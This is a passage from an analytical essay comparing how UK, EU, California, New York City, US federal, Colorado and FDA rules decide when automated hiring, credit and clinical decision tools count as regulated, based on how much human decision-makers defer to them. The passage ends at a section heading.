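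The British reform changed the rules for covered decisions more than the test for which decisions are covered. An organization can now make most significant decisions by automation alone, without a contract, consent or specific legal authority. It must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The EU court decided SCHUFA after Britain left the EU, so British courts may take the ruling into account but are not bound by it. A company that sells credit scores in Britain therefore can't be sure whether it makes automated decisions or only supplies information.

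California reached a similar threshold after starting with a much broader one. The state's privacy statute required its regulator to write rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) but didn't define the term. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, an early draft from late 2023 would have covered technology that a business used "to make or execute a decision or facilitate human decision making." The phrase is nearly the same as in the 2019 Algorithmic Accountability Act, and taken literally it would have covered both of the chain's offices.

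The regulator narrowed the definition twice. Its formal proposal of November 2024 covered tools that "substantially facilitate" a decision, meaning that the output was a "key factor" in it. Under that wording, the reading office would have been covered only if the score weighed heavily in the recruiter's decision. The final text, which Winters and colleagues reproduce, drops "facilitate." It covers only tools that replace or substantially replace human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output "to make a decision without human involvement."

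Human involvement has three parts, and a reviewer who fails any of them doesn't count. The chain's recruiters could fail each part in a different way:

- **Knowledge.** The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output. A recruiter who thinks a score of 41 means a 41% chance of success, when it is really a ranking, would fail.
- **Analysis.** The reviewer must analyze the output and any other information relevant to the decision. The recruiter in the approving office would fail this part, however well trained or senior she is.
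- **Authority.** The reviewer must be able to make or change the decision based on that analysis. A junior recruiter who may only confirm what the tool recommends would fail.

The recruiter in the reading office passes all three, so California's rules don't cover the tool there, however often she defers to it. The rules can also cover too much. Suppose a recruiter sees only names and scores, and rejects half of the tool's recommendations on a hunch. The rules might cover the tool because she hasn't analyzed the relevant information, even though she hardly defers to it. California in effect regulates poor review as a stand-in for deference.

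The rules take effect on January 1, 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls the definition "a relatively high bar," and points out that many employers will escape for other reasons. The rules apply only to businesses that meet at least one of three conditions:

- they have more than about \$28 million in annual revenue;
- they process the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year;
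- they earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

A covered employer must notify applicants before using the tool. The notice must explain, among other things, whether the output is the only factor in the decision and what part a human plays. Applicants can later ask how the tool processed their information. Businesses must normally let people opt out of ADMT or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. However, Zweifel-Keegan notes an exception for tools that employers use solely to assess whether someone can do the job, provided the tools work for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. The approving office might therefore have to give applicants an explanation but not a human decision.

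### The score that outweighs the others

New York City's Local Law 144 requires less deference. It covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's discretion, so a tool can fall under the law even if a person reads every file and makes every decision. The approving office relies on the score alone, so the law covers its tool. In the reading office, the law applies only if the recruiter gives the score more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule conclusions she drew from other evidence.

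Comparing weights can give strange results. Suppose an employer uses a tool's score and nine other criteria. If the score counts for 15% of the total and each of the others for about 9.4%, the score outweighs each of the others, so the law applies. If the employer instead uses only a score and an interview, and the score counts for 45%, the interview outweighs it. The score now has three times as much weight, but the law doesn't apply unless the employer also lets the score overrule other conclusions.

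Weights can also be misleading, because a criterion has little influence on the outcome if all the applicants score about the same on it. Suppose the interview counts for 60% and the tool for 40%. The interviewer gives everyone between 70 and 75 out of 100, while the tool's scores run from 20 to 95. The interview can then change an applicant's total by at most three points, while the tool can change it by up to 30. The tool practically determines the ranking, even though the interview has the larger weight.

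An employer could even split the tool's output into separate "skills" and "experience" scores. If each counted for 30% and the interview for 40%, neither score would outweigh the interview. The city's rule, read literally, might then not cover a tool that supplies 60% of the total score.

The US federal government uses a looser threshold for its own agencies. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, treats AI as "high-impact" if its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies had a year to adopt safeguards for these systems, including testing, impact assessments, monitoring and a way for people to appeal. The Biden administration's 2024 memorandum also used the phrase "principal basis," and the Trump administration kept it while reversing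 much other AI policy.

The memorandum wouldn't apply to a retail chain, but a federal agency might use the same tool to hire office managers. If its recruiter approved a list, the score would clearly be a principal basis for her decisions. If she read every file, the agency would have to judge how much the score mattered. The phrase "a principal basis" allows a decision to have more than one. A score that counts for 45% alongside an interview would arguably qualify, while one that counts for 15% among ten criteria probably wouldn't. The federal formula gives a more sensible answer than New York City's in both cases, but it is also vaguer, so two agencies could easily apply it differently.

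### Tools that "facilitate" or "assist"

The lowest thresholds cover tools that only help a person decide. California's 2023 draft set a threshold at this level, as did the 2022 Algorithmic Accountability Act, which covers systems whose result "serves as a basis" for a decision. Colorado's new law on automated decision-making technology starts with a similarly broad category, outputs that "make, guide or assist" a decision, but applies only if the output materially influences the decision.

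A low threshold makes it harder for companies to escape regulation by adding a reviewer, but it also covers tools that nobody defers to. A law can set more than one threshold. The IAPP compared California's early draft with the broadest part of Colorado's older privacy regulations, which covers "human involved automated processing." Those regulations distinguish between decisions that nobody reviews, decisions that a person merely reviews, and decisions in which a person meaningfully considers the data and can change the outcome. People can opt out of profiling for important decisions if there is no review or only superficial review. If a person is meaningfully involved, the company may refuse the request but must provide information about the process. The approving office would therefore have to offer an opt-out, while the reading office could refuse one if it provided information about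 its process. This seems a reasonable way to increase duties with deference, although companies could dispute two boundaries instead of one.

The following table assumes that the chain uses its statistical model, and that each law otherwise applies to the employer.

| Operative words | Reading office | Approving office |
|---|---|---|
| EU: "based solely" on automated processing | Outside | Inside, because approval is a token gesture |
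| EU after SCHUFA, for an outside supplier: the user "draws strongly" on the score | Supplier inside if the recruiter draws strongly on it | Supplier inside |
| UK: "no meaningful human involvement" | Probably outside | Inside |
| California's final rules: "without human involvement" | Outside | Inside |
| New York City: "substantially assist or replace" | Inside if the score outweighs each other criterion or overrules other conclusions | Inside |
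| US federal agencies: "a principal basis" | Inside if the score is a main reason for decisions | Inside |
| California's 2023 draft: "facilitate" | Inside | Inside |

The wordings also require different evidence. To show that human involvement was meaningful, an employer can produce training records, job descriptions and logs of which files a recruiter opened. This evidence is imperfect but easy to produce. Whether the recruiter "draws strongly" on a score, or treats it as "a principal basis," depends on what she would have done without it. Her log can't show that, though a sudden jump in rejections at a cutoff score might. A legislature that moves from testing for meaningful involvement to testing for reliance on the score targets deference more directly, but makes the law harder to enforce.

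### Who decided that Local Law 144 applied

New York City is the best place to look for avoidance because it has enforced its law since July 2023. Jacob Metcalf, who co-wrote *Null Compliance*, said in an interview that employers have "almost unlimited discretion" to decide whether the law applies to them, according to a summary by New York's society of accountants (NYSSCPA, 2024). The same summary says the city's first proposed rule would have required audits from employers using most automated hiring tools, but the final version was narrower.

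Because of this discretion, the student investigators in *Null Compliance* couldn't tell whether the many employers without a published audit were breaking the law or not covered by it. The researchers call this absence of published audits "null compliance."

Employers had reasons to avoid coverage. Rejected applicants can use a published audit with a bad result as evidence in a discrimination claim. The penalty for ignoring the law is at most \$500 for a first violation and \$1,500 for each later one, though daily violations can add up. In a borderline case, an employer could avoid coverage by deciding that its recruiters give the interview slightly more weight than the tool's output. The employer might sincerely believe this, because people are poor judges of how much they rely on machines.

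The state comptroller's December 2025 audit shows how unlikely the city was to check. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department clearly missed problems visible from outside. But the auditors called these cases "potential," and they presumably faced the same difficulty as the student investigators, because a company's website can show that an audit is missing but not how much its recruiters rely on a score.

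The audit also criticized how the city handled complaints, as DLA Piper notes. The department received only two complaints about automated hiring tools in the first two years, and the city's helpline misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls. Better call handling would help, but applicants normally learn about a tool from the employer's notice, and an employer that considers its tool exempt doesn't have to give one. The applicants harmed by a wrong exemption are therefore the least likely to know they have something to complain about.

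This evidence shows that employers could have reorganized their hiring, or misdescribed it, to escape the law at little risk, but it doesn't prove that they did. DLA Piper expects the audit to increase pressure on the department and advises employers to prepare for stricter enforcement. To enforce the law more strictly, the department would need a way to find employers that have quietly exempted themselves.

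The city could require every employer that scores applicants with software to file a short statement naming the tool, describing how recruiters use the score and, if the employer considers the tool exempt, explaining why. This duty would depend only on using the software, which is much easier to verify than deference, while the duty to commission an audit could still depend on the score's role. M-25-21 similarly lists uses presumed to be high-impact, so an agency has to justify treating one of them as exempt. The EU's AI Act also requires a provider that relies on the exemption in Article 6(3) to document its reasons. An employer's stated reason might still be wrong, but an inspector could compare it with the recruiters' logs and decisions.

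## Colorado's test of material influence

Colorado's new law comes close to defining regulated software by human deference. From January 1, 2027, it covers software whose output "materially influences" a consequential decision. Under draft rules, the state would presume this influence if a decision-maker saw the output and then decided in line with it, unless the company could show that the output hardly mattered.

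### From "high-risk" systems to influence on decisions

Colorado's first attempt was Senate Bill 24-205, which the legal blog Byte Back (2026) describes as the first comprehensive state AI law in the US. It required developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems to use reasonable care. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the aim was to protect people from algorithmic discrimination.

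A system's part in a decision already mattered under the 2024 law, which used the phrase "substantial factor." According to Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*, a system met that standard if it assisted a high-risk decision and was capable of altering it. A score that a recruiter saw but always ignored might therefore have counted, because it could have changed her decision.

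Colorado never implemented the 2024 law, as Zweifel-Keegan notes. Governor Jared Polis convened a working group to deal with complaints about it, and on May 14, 2026, he signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189. According to FPF (the Future of Privacy Forum), the new law includes several of the group's recommendations. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act, publishes draft rules* (2026) lists the duties the legislature dropped, including risk-management programs, impact assessments and reasonable care.

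The remaining duties are mostly to inform people. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a deployer must give notice that it uses a covered tool. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain it and describe the tool's role. The person can then ask to correct wrong data and to have a human reconsider the case. Developers must give their customers documentation, but only for uses that they marketed, configured or contracted for, so they don't have to anticipate every other use. The act has no size threshold, and Zweifel-Keegan points out that it also applies to nonprofits. A small firm or a charity outside California's rules could therefore have duties in Colorado.

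### The two-part test and its exclusions

The act defines ADMT broadly, as technology that processes personal data and produces output that people use to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about someone. The duties apply only if the output also materially influences a consequential decision, which means that:

- the output is more than a trivial factor in the decision (in the act's words, a "non-de minimis factor"); and
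- the output "affects the outcome," for instance by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending or classifying, or by "otherwise meaningfully altering" how someone makes the decision.

The act's examples make "affects the outcome" a looser test than strict cause and effect. If a recruiter invites the top ten applicants in a ranking without opening their files, the act probably covers the ranking even if she would have chosen the same ten after reading everything. The ranking changed nobody's result, but it altered how she decided by replacing her reading. A regulator could also argue that any ranking affects the outcome, because the act lists ranking as a way of doing so. That would make the second requirement almost redundant, since nearly every hiring tool ranks or scores people.

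The act mainly regulates tools by their role, but some of its exclusions depend on technique. It exempts calculators, databases, spell-checkers and other ordinary software by name. It also exempts spreadsheets that "require human analysis" and don't use machine learning, large language models or foundation models (large AI models that companies adapt to many uses). The retail chain's points table would be exempt if a recruiter had to interpret the totals. If the spreadsheet automatically rejected applicants with low totals, it would no longer require human analysis, and the chain would presumably lose the exemption. It is less clear whether the exemption applies if the recruiter is supposed to interpret the totals but simply follows them. She may defer to the spreadsheet as much as she would to a statistical model, but the act may cover only the model.

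The act exempts general-purpose chatbots that give consumers information or recommendations in ordinary language, if nobody has marketed, configured, contracted for or intended them for consequential decisions and an acceptable use policy forbids such use. The exemption protects a chatbot's developer when a customer breaks the policy. It probably does not protect the customer, because it depends on whether "a person" intended the technology for a consequential decision, and a recruiter who pastes in 87 résumés and asks for a ranking has that intention.

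The act also exempts tools that people use solely to summarize, organize, translate or draft material for human review. A summary that lists an applicant's previous jobs clearly falls within this exemption, but one that adds "lacks leadership presence" is closer to an assessment. The draft rules of August 2026 treat any "opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion" as an inference, which can count as material influence. An employer that uses a language model to condense résumés would therefore need to check whether the summaries contain such statements.

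### How small is "de minimis"?

The act lets the attorney general write rules, including presumptions, on the meaning of "materially influence." In its August *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the Colorado Department of Law offered two definitions of a de minimis factor and asked the public to choose.

Under Standard 1, a factor is de minimis only if its impact on the outcome is "trifling, trivial, or incidental." It doesn't become de minimis just because another factor mattered more. Under Standard 2, a factor is de minimis if it isn't "a substantial factor," and it may qualify if independent factors played "a significantly larger role." Fisher Phillips' *Colorado releases proposed rulebook for AI-assisted hiring and employment decisions* explains that Standard 1 would probably cover a recommendation that merely nudges a decision, while Standard 2 lets employers argue that a person's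 own analysis drove the decision.

Suppose a tool's score counts for 15% of an applicant's total, and nine other criteria make up the other 85%. Standard 1 would probably cover the tool, since 15% can easily decide a close case, but Standard 2 probably wouldn't, because the other criteria together matter far more. If the score and an interview each count for half, the interview doesn't play a larger role, so both standards should cover the tool.

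The factors in Standard 2 also include whether the decision-maker analyzed other information, understood the subject and had the authority to change the result. These factors closely resemble California's conditions for human involvement, so Standard 2 moves Colorado toward California's higher threshold.

Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, says the department adopted Standard 2 in a revised draft of October 6. Crenshaw supports the choice, as does SIFMA (2026), a securities industry trade association, although SIFMA wanted the standard strengthened.

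### When the state would presume influence

Both August versions contain the same presumption, and Crenshaw's comments show that the October draft keeps it. It applies to an output that constrains the options, sets a threshold, or ranks, scores, classifies, recommends or predicts, if three conditions are met:

- the output pertains to the person whom the decision is about;
- the decision-maker reviewed it before or during the decision, or the company used it to screen the information she received;
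- the output is consistent with the outcome.

The output must pertain to the person, so the rule doesn't cover general forecasts. Software might predict that a store needs two managers rather than three, and somebody would lose a job as a result, but the prediction isn't about any applicant. Software that advises the chain to interview only people with five years' experience is harder to classify. It sets a threshold, which the rule mentions, but the threshold arguably doesn't pertain to a particular person until someone applies it.

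An employer can usually find out whether a recruiter opened a score, at least if the software keeps a log. The words about screening matter because they cover people whose scores nobody opened. If a tool passes 100 of 1,000 applicants to a recruiter, the presumption can still apply to the other 900. SIFMA asked the department to recognize that "automated out-sorting for human review" does not materially influence a decision. This is reasonable when a person properly examines the cases the software refers. But if SIFMA's proposal also covered the 900 applicants whom nobody examines, the rules would miss errors of omission.

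Consistency is easy to judge when a tool recommends yes or no, but harder when it gives only a score. Rejecting an applicant with a score of 62 looks consistent if the recruiter also rejected everyone below 62, but not if she interviewed several people with scores in the fifties. The condition can also fail to cover partial influence. Suppose a manager plans to offer a new employee \$70,000, software recommends \$60,000, and the manager settles on \$64,000. The software lowered the offer by \$6,000, but the company could say the offer was inconsistent with the recommendation. The act might still apply, since the output affected the outcome, but the state would have to prove it without the presumption.

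### Four recruiters, the same ten names

The full August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) gives the example of an employer that uses software to pick 10 of 87 applicants for interviews. Suppose instead that the software only ranks the 87, and four recruiters at different companies all invite the top ten. Ana opens none of the files. Ben reads every file, writes down his ten choices and only then looks at the ranking. Carla reads every file with the ranking beside it, and would have picked the same ten without it. Dev also reads every file with the ranking beside it, but drops four of his own choices to match the software.

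| Recruiter | Does the presumption apply? | Rebuttal under Standard 1 | Rebuttal under Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | None | None |
| Ben | Arguably not, if he had finished deciding | His dated list | His list, plus proof that he read the files |
| Carla | Yes | Difficult without an earlier record | Proof that she read the files, that they support her choices, and that she had the necessary knowledge and authority |
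| Dev | Yes | Difficult, and rightly so | The same evidence as Carla |

The difference between the standards matters most for Carla and Dev, whose records may look identical. Standard 1 accepts evidence such as an independent judgment the recruiter recorded before the output became available, or proof that she never viewed it. Carla has neither, so her employer might be covered even though the software changed nothing. Standard 2 accepts evidence that the recruiter independently reviewed other substantial information and that the outcome fits it. Dev can probably offer this too, since the files of ten highly ranked applicants are likely to contain good reasons for inviting them. His employer might then not be covered, even though the software kept four people from getting an interview.

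By choosing Standard 2, the department accepted more of the risk in Dev's case to spare employers like Carla's. That trade is questionable because the 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues suggests that reading the evidence doesn't reliably stop people from deferring. The state could try to show that the ranking played more than a small role in Dev's choices, for example by comparing them with his choices before his company bought the software. But it would need a lot of data.

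Fixed rules are a simpler ground for rebuttal. Suppose a company has a written rule against interviewing applicants without a management certificate and applies it consistently. An applicant without the certificate would have been denied an interview regardless of the software's output. Standard 1 mentions such a rule, giving the example of a minimum grade average, and Crenshaw reports that the October draft also accepts "consistently applied hard cut-offs".

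### Correlation and the burden of proof

The Chamber of Commerce objects that the presumption "conflates correlation with causation." The presumption applies even when a trained reviewer reaches the software's conclusion for independent reasons, so Crenshaw argues that it "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it."

A recruiter and a tool can often agree without any deference. Suppose each judges 90% of applicants correctly and their mistakes are unrelated. On yes-or-no decisions, they will agree 82% of the time, because both are right in 81% of cases and both are wrong in 1%. If each improves to 95%, they will agree 90.5% of the time, so the presumption applies more often as both become more accurate. In the Dane County bail trial, the judge's decisions also frequently matched recommendations that the judge never saw.

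Agreement is poor proof of influence, but a presumption based on it can still be useful because it settles who has to produce evidence. The employer is much better placed to do this than the state. A recruiter can write a two-line note before opening a score, but an investigator can't reconstruct the recruiter's thinking a year later. The act already requires deployers to keep, for at least three years, the records they need to demonstrate compliance. In New York City, by contrast, employers could decide that their tools were exempt without having to tell anyone why.

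A mistaken presumption would also place a fairly small burden on Carla's employer. It would have to send 77 explanations and offer human review where commercially reasonable, which is much less work than the impact assessments under the 2024 law. The employer would still face some legal risk, because a rejected applicant could use the explanation in a discrimination claim. The applicant couldn't sue for a violation of the act's own rules, because only the attorney general can enforce them.

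Crenshaw wants the department to strike the condition about consistency. That change alone would apply the presumption even to decisions that contradict the software, which would be worse for employers. The Chamber avoids this by proposing a standard based on whether the decision-maker had authority, understood the subject and independently reviewed the relevant information. This would bring Colorado even closer to California, and Dev's employer would probably still escape. The Chamber also complains that the presumption removes the incentive to have people review outputs. This objection was stronger against Standard 1 than it is against Standard 2, which accepts independent review as a rebuttal.

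Another of the Chamber's requests would bring back a definition based on technique. It wants the department to confirm that software applying "deterministic, pre-set human criteria," such as if-then rules, isn't covered, arguing that such software exercises no discretion. But an official who follows the software may exercise none either. Depending on its wording, the exemption could include a formula like the one that cut Medicaid benefits in Idaho.

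A better argument against the presumption is that the employer may not hold the records, because a vendor may run the software and keep the log of who opened which score. In August, the department asked whether vendors should have to help deployers meet their duties, and who should be responsible if a staffing agency operates a tool and an employer relies on the result. The final rules need to answer these questions so that the burden of proof falls on someone who can meet it.

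Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a summary of comments that the researcher Kerry Thornhill filed in October, calls for records made at the time of the decision that show what a human decision-maker "actually considered." This would make it harder for companies to invent reasons after someone complains. Thornhill also wants companies to separate the factors behind a tool's output from their own reasons for acting on it. A job applicant could then learn, for example, that the employer had recorded four months of relevant experience but required twelve, and could challenge the record or the use of that requirement.

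Consumer groups think the proposals are too lenient on companies. In July, EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay asked for a broader definition of consequential decisions and for risk assessments before companies deploy a tool. They also asked the department to clarify the limits of the "right to cure," under which the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. In October, EPIC called the proposed rules for the act a positive step, but its counsel Kara Williams testified that many of them would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility."

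Standard 2 seems open to that criticism. A company could train its recruiters, give them full authority and have them open every file, then argue that its ranking tool is outside the law even if the recruiters almost always follow its rankings. The right to cure makes this fairly low-risk, because a company that is wrong can often correct the violation without a penalty. The attorney general can deny the 60-day cure period if the violation can't be cured, or if the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly, but otherwise the right to cure applies until 2030.

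### Human review after the decision

California uses human involvement to decide whether its rules apply. In Colorado's act, "meaningful human review" is something a person can request after a covered tool has contributed to a decision against her. The reviewer must have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and must:

- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available;
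- have training in how to conduct the review;
- not "default to the system output";
- have enough information to understand the output's intended use, limitations, types of input and main factors.

The act's most direct rule about deference bars reviewers from defaulting to the software's output. The rule is unusual because it concerns how reviewers behave rather than what they know or are authorized to do. A reviewer with the training, the file and the authority could still break it by confirming whatever the software produced.

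The August draft is meant to make such failures less likely. Wherever feasible, the reviewer should not be the person who made the original decision or that person's subordinate, and ADMT may not assist in the review. The company must record who reviewed the decision and when, what evidence was available, and why the reviewer reached the result. If the company refuses a review as commercially unreasonable, it must prove this with specific evidence. Under the draft, reviews of severe and irreversible denials of a basic need, such as housing, are presumed reasonable.

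However, one of the department's examples sets a lower standard. A store uses software to refuse a shopper a credit card, and the shopper asks for a review. The reviewer finds that the software worked properly and that the shopper's credit score was below the threshold, and confirms the refusal without examining the underlying evidence. This fits poorly with the act's requirement to consider primary evidence, though it is efficient. The draft also treats a full reversal as a sign that the review was meaningful, although a careless reviewer can reverse a correct decision.

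The Chamber of Commerce thinks the October version of these rules is still too strict. Crenshaw argues that the act requires only a trained reviewer with the authority to override the decision. That description leaves out the duties to consider primary evidence and not to default to the output.

### Where the rules and the lawsuit stand

Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that at the public hearing on October 26, 2026, business groups from technology, banking and other industries pressed the attorney general to revise the rules. They complained, among other things, that they had little time left to comply, and the Chamber asked for at least 12 months after publication of the final rules. According to Crenshaw, the department had offered only to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations."

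The department does not appear to have adopted final rules by early December. The act requires rules on explanations and on people's rights by January 1, 2027, but rules on material influence are optional. Davis Polk says the act takes effect in January provided the attorney general finishes the rules by then, but the act's effective-date clause contains no such condition. If the rules come late, employers may have to apply the two-part test without a definition of "de minimis," and the attorney general would have to prove influence without the presumption.

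Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued over the 2024 law in April 2026. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported in October that the case was continuing and enforcement was on hold. The hold made little practical difference at the time because the new act hadn't taken effect, and it is unclear whether the hold will last into January. Because the legislature has replaced the law that xAI challenged, the case may settle little about material influence unless xAI also challenges the new act.

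## The US test for clinical decision support software

Colorado's presumption depends on what a decision-maker did with an output, but under US law on medical software, deference matters much earlier, while the developer is still designing the product. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software that helps to diagnose or treat disease. The developer of such software may need FDA clearance or approval before selling it. In December 2016, Congress exempted some clinical decision support software in the 21st Century Cures Act. To qualify, the software must let health professionals check the reasons for its recommendations, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

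*The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures* (2018) describes the act as an attempt to end confusion about the FDA's powers, which arguably never covered some of the software the act exempts. The health secretary can still bring exempt software back under the FDA, after a period for public comment, by finding that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

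### The four criteria

The agency's current guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), sets out the act's criteria. Software is exempt only if it meets all four:

1. **Inputs.** The developer does not intend it to acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from laboratory test instruments, or signals or patterns from sensors.
2. **Medical information.** It displays, analyzes or prints information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
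3. **Recommendations.** It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. **Independent review.** It enables the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations," so that the developer does not intend her to "rely primarily" on them when deciding about a patient.

The criteria on inputs and medical information have little to do with deference. A program that analyzes mammograms is a device no matter how carefully radiologists check its marks, but a program that uses a radiologist's written report can be exempt. The FDA treats a single blood glucose result as medical information and a stream of readings from a glucose monitor as a pattern, though it acknowledges that there is a continuum between them.

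The criterion on independent review is the part of the test that concerns deference. "Rely primarily" is a fairly high threshold, close to the "principal basis" that US agencies use for their own AI. The words "so that" express the law's central assumption that a professional who can review the basis of a recommendation will not rely primarily on the recommendation itself. The same test applies whether or not the software uses AI, so it covers both a neural network and a published points table. The exemption covers only software for professionals, so a program that recommends treatment to patients or their families remains a device.

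To enable independent review, the FDA recommends that developers provide:

- the software's purpose, intended users and intended patients;
- the inputs it needs and how to obtain them;
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested the algorithm, including the data;
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected data.

Documentation alone can decide whether a product is a device. In one of the agency's examples, software searches a database of clinical studies and ranks chemotherapy drugs for a patient. It can be exempt because it gives the doctor the full study reports and shows which studies best match the patient. Another program ranks depression treatments in much the same way but does neither, so it is a device. A third suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites.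 It is also a device, partly because the doctor can't tell which variables influenced the suggestions.

### How automation bias narrowed the exemption in 2022

The Cures Act does not specify how many options software must offer or how quickly a clinician must decide. FDA addressed both points in its September 2022 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*. The agency reasoned that people are more likely to accept a single answer than to weigh it against other information, and that urgent decisions leave too little time to weigh anything. It concluded that software which gives a single specific output, or supports a time-critical decision, directs a clinician's judgment instead of supporting it, and therefore failed the criterion on recommendations.

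The agency also classed a risk score for a specific disease as a single output. A program that estimated a patient's chance of a heart attack was therefore a device, even if it showed the whole calculation. A list of treatments, even a ranked one, could still qualify for the exemption.

Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* found the exemption significantly narrower than in the agency's 2019 draft. In February 2023, the CDS Coalition, an industry group, petitioned the FDA to withdraw the guidance because it differed so much from the draft the public had commented on, according to the National Law Review. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, thought the agency had added conditions that the act arguably did not support.

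The critics had a good textual argument about single outputs, since one recommendation is still a recommendation. The FDA also had thin evidence for its account of automation bias. It cited one conference paper from 2004, and later research is mixed. In the radiology experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, a list of possible diagnoses, the format the FDA favored, raised the risk of following wrong suggestions. Shaw and Nave found that a time limit did not make people defer more, although their subjects were lay people solving puzzles, who are a poor model for nurses in an emergency. Still, the act's test depends partly on whether professionals rely "primarily" on software, and an agency can hardly judge that without some theory of when people over-rely. The FDA's theory seems to fit the criterion on independent review better than the one on recommendations.

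### What changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced the guidance on January 6, 2026, but the four criteria in the act stayed the same. Commissioner Makary said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation," according to Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. They note that the agency did not ask for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size.

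FDA now considers time pressure only under the independent review criterion, where it asks whether the clinician has enough time to consider the basis of the recommendation. This reasoning is more flexible than before, though urgent software usually remains a device. In FDA's public presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (March 2026), an official said that software predicting harm within 24 hours does not necessarily fail the test. Use in intensive care does not settle the question either.

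The larger change is that the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that gives a single output, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Such software still fails the criterion on recommendations, so it legally remains a device. This policy, known as enforcement discretion, extends to single risk scores. The agency also dropped its 2022 statement that single outputs may make automation bias more likely. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates "incremental," which is fair for urgent software but understates the change for risk scores.

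The FDA gives examples of the new policy but no method for deciding when only one option is appropriate. One example is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotic use. Several antibiotics are often reasonable, and a developer that prefers to offer a single answer has an incentive to conclude that the alternatives are inappropriate.

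The FDA also changed how it treats software that matches patients to cancer drugs. In 2022, software that used a patient's diagnosis and biopsy results to identify a specific approved chemotherapy drug was a device. Under the 2026 guidance, software can be exempt if it uses the same kind of information to show that a patient belongs to the group for which the FDA approved a particular drug. An oncologist might act on either output in the same way.

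On January 29, the FDA reissued the guidance to delete leftover wording about time-critical decisions. The FDA's website still listed it as final in September 2026, and the agency does not appear to have revised it since. Because guidance is not binding, a later commissioner could end the leniency without going to Congress. The affected products would already have been devices before that change.

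### One sepsis model, three outputs

Suppose a developer builds a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model uses the patient's age, diagnosis, laboratory results and one set of vital signs. It uses no images or continuous monitoring, so it meets the criteria on inputs and medical information. The developer could sell it in three forms.

A surgeon has all afternoon to plan a patient's discharge. The software suggests an early clinic visit, home nursing or a repeat blood test. It shows the facts behind each suggestion, including a raised white blood cell count, and warns that one test result is missing. If the developer also explains how it built and tested the model, this version should be exempt under both the 2022 and the 2026 guidance.

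**A single recommendation.** The facts and documentation are the same, but the software now tells the surgeon only that the patient has a 12% chance of sepsis within 30 days and should have home nursing. This software was a device in 2022 and still is, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if home nursing is the only clinically appropriate option.

The hospital runs the model on its wards, and the software sends a nurse an urgent alert when a patient may already have sepsis. Both versions of the FDA's guidance include almost exactly this example and classify the software as a device. Showing the nurse the same reasons doesn't exempt the software, because the nurse is unlikely to have time to review them.

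| Form of output | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| List of options with reasons, for a decision that can wait | Exempt | Exempt |
| Single recommendation with reasons, for a decision that can wait | Device | Device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is appropriate |
| Urgent alarm, with or without reasons | Device | Device |

The urgent software would still fail the criterion on independent review if it gave the nurse three possible explanations for her patient's sudden fever, because she would have only minutes to act. The inputs can also determine whether software is a device. If the discharge software analyzed hourly heart rate and oxygen readings, the FDA would probably treat them as a pattern, and the software would be a device even if it only listed options.

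It is hard to say how far ahead a prediction must look to count as non-urgent. The FDA would enforce the device rules against software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours, but not against software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. It still considers software time-critical if it predicts when heart failure patients will need hospital care, but does not specify a period. A five-day sepsis forecast would therefore be a borderline case. The developer could ask the agency for its view, or advertise a 30-day forecast and rely on doctors to notice that the patients with the highest scores tend to fall ill first.

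The test's results match deference only loosely. Nurses may ignore an alarm that has often been wrong, while surgeons may accept a 30-day score without reading the reasons. Yet the alarm is a device, and the FDA might not regulate the score. An alarm's mistake can kill someone within hours, and nurses may come to treat silence as reassurance and miss a patient whom the software failed to flag. Those are good reasons to regulate alarms strictly, but they concern the danger of a mistake rather than whether a clinician can review the software's reasoning.

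### Does the ability to review lead to review?

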